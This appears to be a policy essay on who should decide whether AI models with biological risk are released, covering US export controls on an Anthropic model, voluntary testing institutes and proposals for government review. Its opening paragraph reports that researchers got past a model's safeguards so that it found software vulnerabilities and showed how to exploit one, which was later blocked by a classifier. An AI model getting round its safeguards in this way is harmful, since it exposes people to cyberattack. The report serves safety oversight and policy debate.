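In a statement quoted in MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Graham Turner, in *Anthropic Expands Life Sciences Push With Claude Science*, adds that the researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said that other public models could find the same flaws. It later trained a classifier that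 it says blocks the method more than 99% of the time.

Accounts differ on whether biology played any part. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic launches Claude Science for pharma researchers* mentions biological and chemical weapons alongside cyberattacks, but as examples of what the safeguards were meant to prevent. Accounts of what the Amazon researchers found mention only software. Biology was therefore probably not the reason, although nearly all the details come from Anthropic.

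The order would also have done little to prevent biological misuse. Fable 5 was already passing almost every biology question to Opus 4.8, which stayed available throughout. The order also barred people by nationality, so it kept out a foreign scientist at an American vaccine laboratory but not an American who intended misuse.

### Testing institutes in the UK and elsewhere

The UK AI Security Institute tests AI models for biological risks, among others. When the government founded the institute in 2023, it said the institute would not be a regulator. The institute can't require developers to submit models or stop a release. Japan, Singapore and Canada have set up similar bodies, which also depend mainly on developers' cooperation.

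This arrangement has some advantages. No legal definition limits what testers examine, so they can study how much a model helps experts, or test the version meant for vetted scientists, as soon as a developer gives them access. A developer may also share more with a partner than with an inspector who could use the results against it. Testers can get a weakness corrected even without legal power, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra.

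Voluntary testing works best with companies that already take the risk seriously. A developer that expects a bad result can decline to take part, and the many small teams that publish biological models may never have contact with a testing institute.

### Should an outside body decide?

People who want an outside body to decide point first to the companies' conflict of interest. A government body could also consider the combined effect of several companies' models and use intelligence that no company has about foreign laboratories.

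Bettelheim and Owens report growing calls for the government to review new models and set safety standards in place of today's voluntary consultations. Tom Inglesby told them the public needs to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful models for national security risks. Anthropic also supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases. During the export dispute, it asked for a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). The company had reason to stress fairness then, since it said the government had given it no detailed written reasons.

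A decision made by a government agency is not automatically independent. Under the June executive order, the director of the National Security Agency both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) criticises this arrangement because nobody outside it can catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers' money, assess the standards while agencies keep the final decision. The proposal concerns hacking, and a version for biology would need centres with virologists and laboratories.

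Secrecy is harder to avoid when regulating biology than in most other fields, because a detailed account of why a model is dangerous could help someone misuse it. But if the reasons stay secret, neither the developer nor the public can tell whether an agency's decision was sound. The agency could publish its criteria, its conclusion and the general kind of evidence it used, and let outsiders with clearance read the rest.

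Earlier drafts of the executive order reportedly gave the government 90 days with each model, and the law firm A&O Shearman describes the cut to 30 days as a compromise between officials concerned with national security and those opposed to regulation. Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 84 days apart, so a 90-day review of the first would still have been running when the second was ready. But 30 days is very short for a trial in which experts write and grade long plans. A reviewer could let the company release the model with biology blocked while the review continues, as Anthropic did on its own with Fable 5.

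Governments may also lack expertise. The companies know their models best, and few people understand both the models and dangerous biology. SecureBio develops evaluations for the EU and the US and also tests OpenAI's models before release. This may be the best use of scarce knowledge, but a government review and a company's outside test could then miss the same problems. Hopkins lists regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees, among the risks in DNA screening. An agency that depends on AI companies for staff and information would face the same risk.

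Competition from abroad limits what any one government can achieve. If the US blocked a model, a developer elsewhere might soon release an equivalent one, and American scientists would have lost the benefits for little gain in safety. Open-weight models are about four months behind, so a block might delay access by months instead of years. Large markets still have some influence. A foreign company that wants European customers has to follow the AI Act, just as a foreign DNA supplier may adopt American screening rules. Access to a market gives governments little influence over a developer that publishes its weights for free and has no sales to lose.

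Unlike a company, which tends to approve models too often, an outside body would tend to refuse them too often. It would be blamed if it approved a model that someone later used in an attack, but patients rarely learn that a treatment came late because officials held back a model. Requiring the body to estimate the harm from delay in each decision, and allowing scientists as well as developers to appeal, would counter some of this bias.
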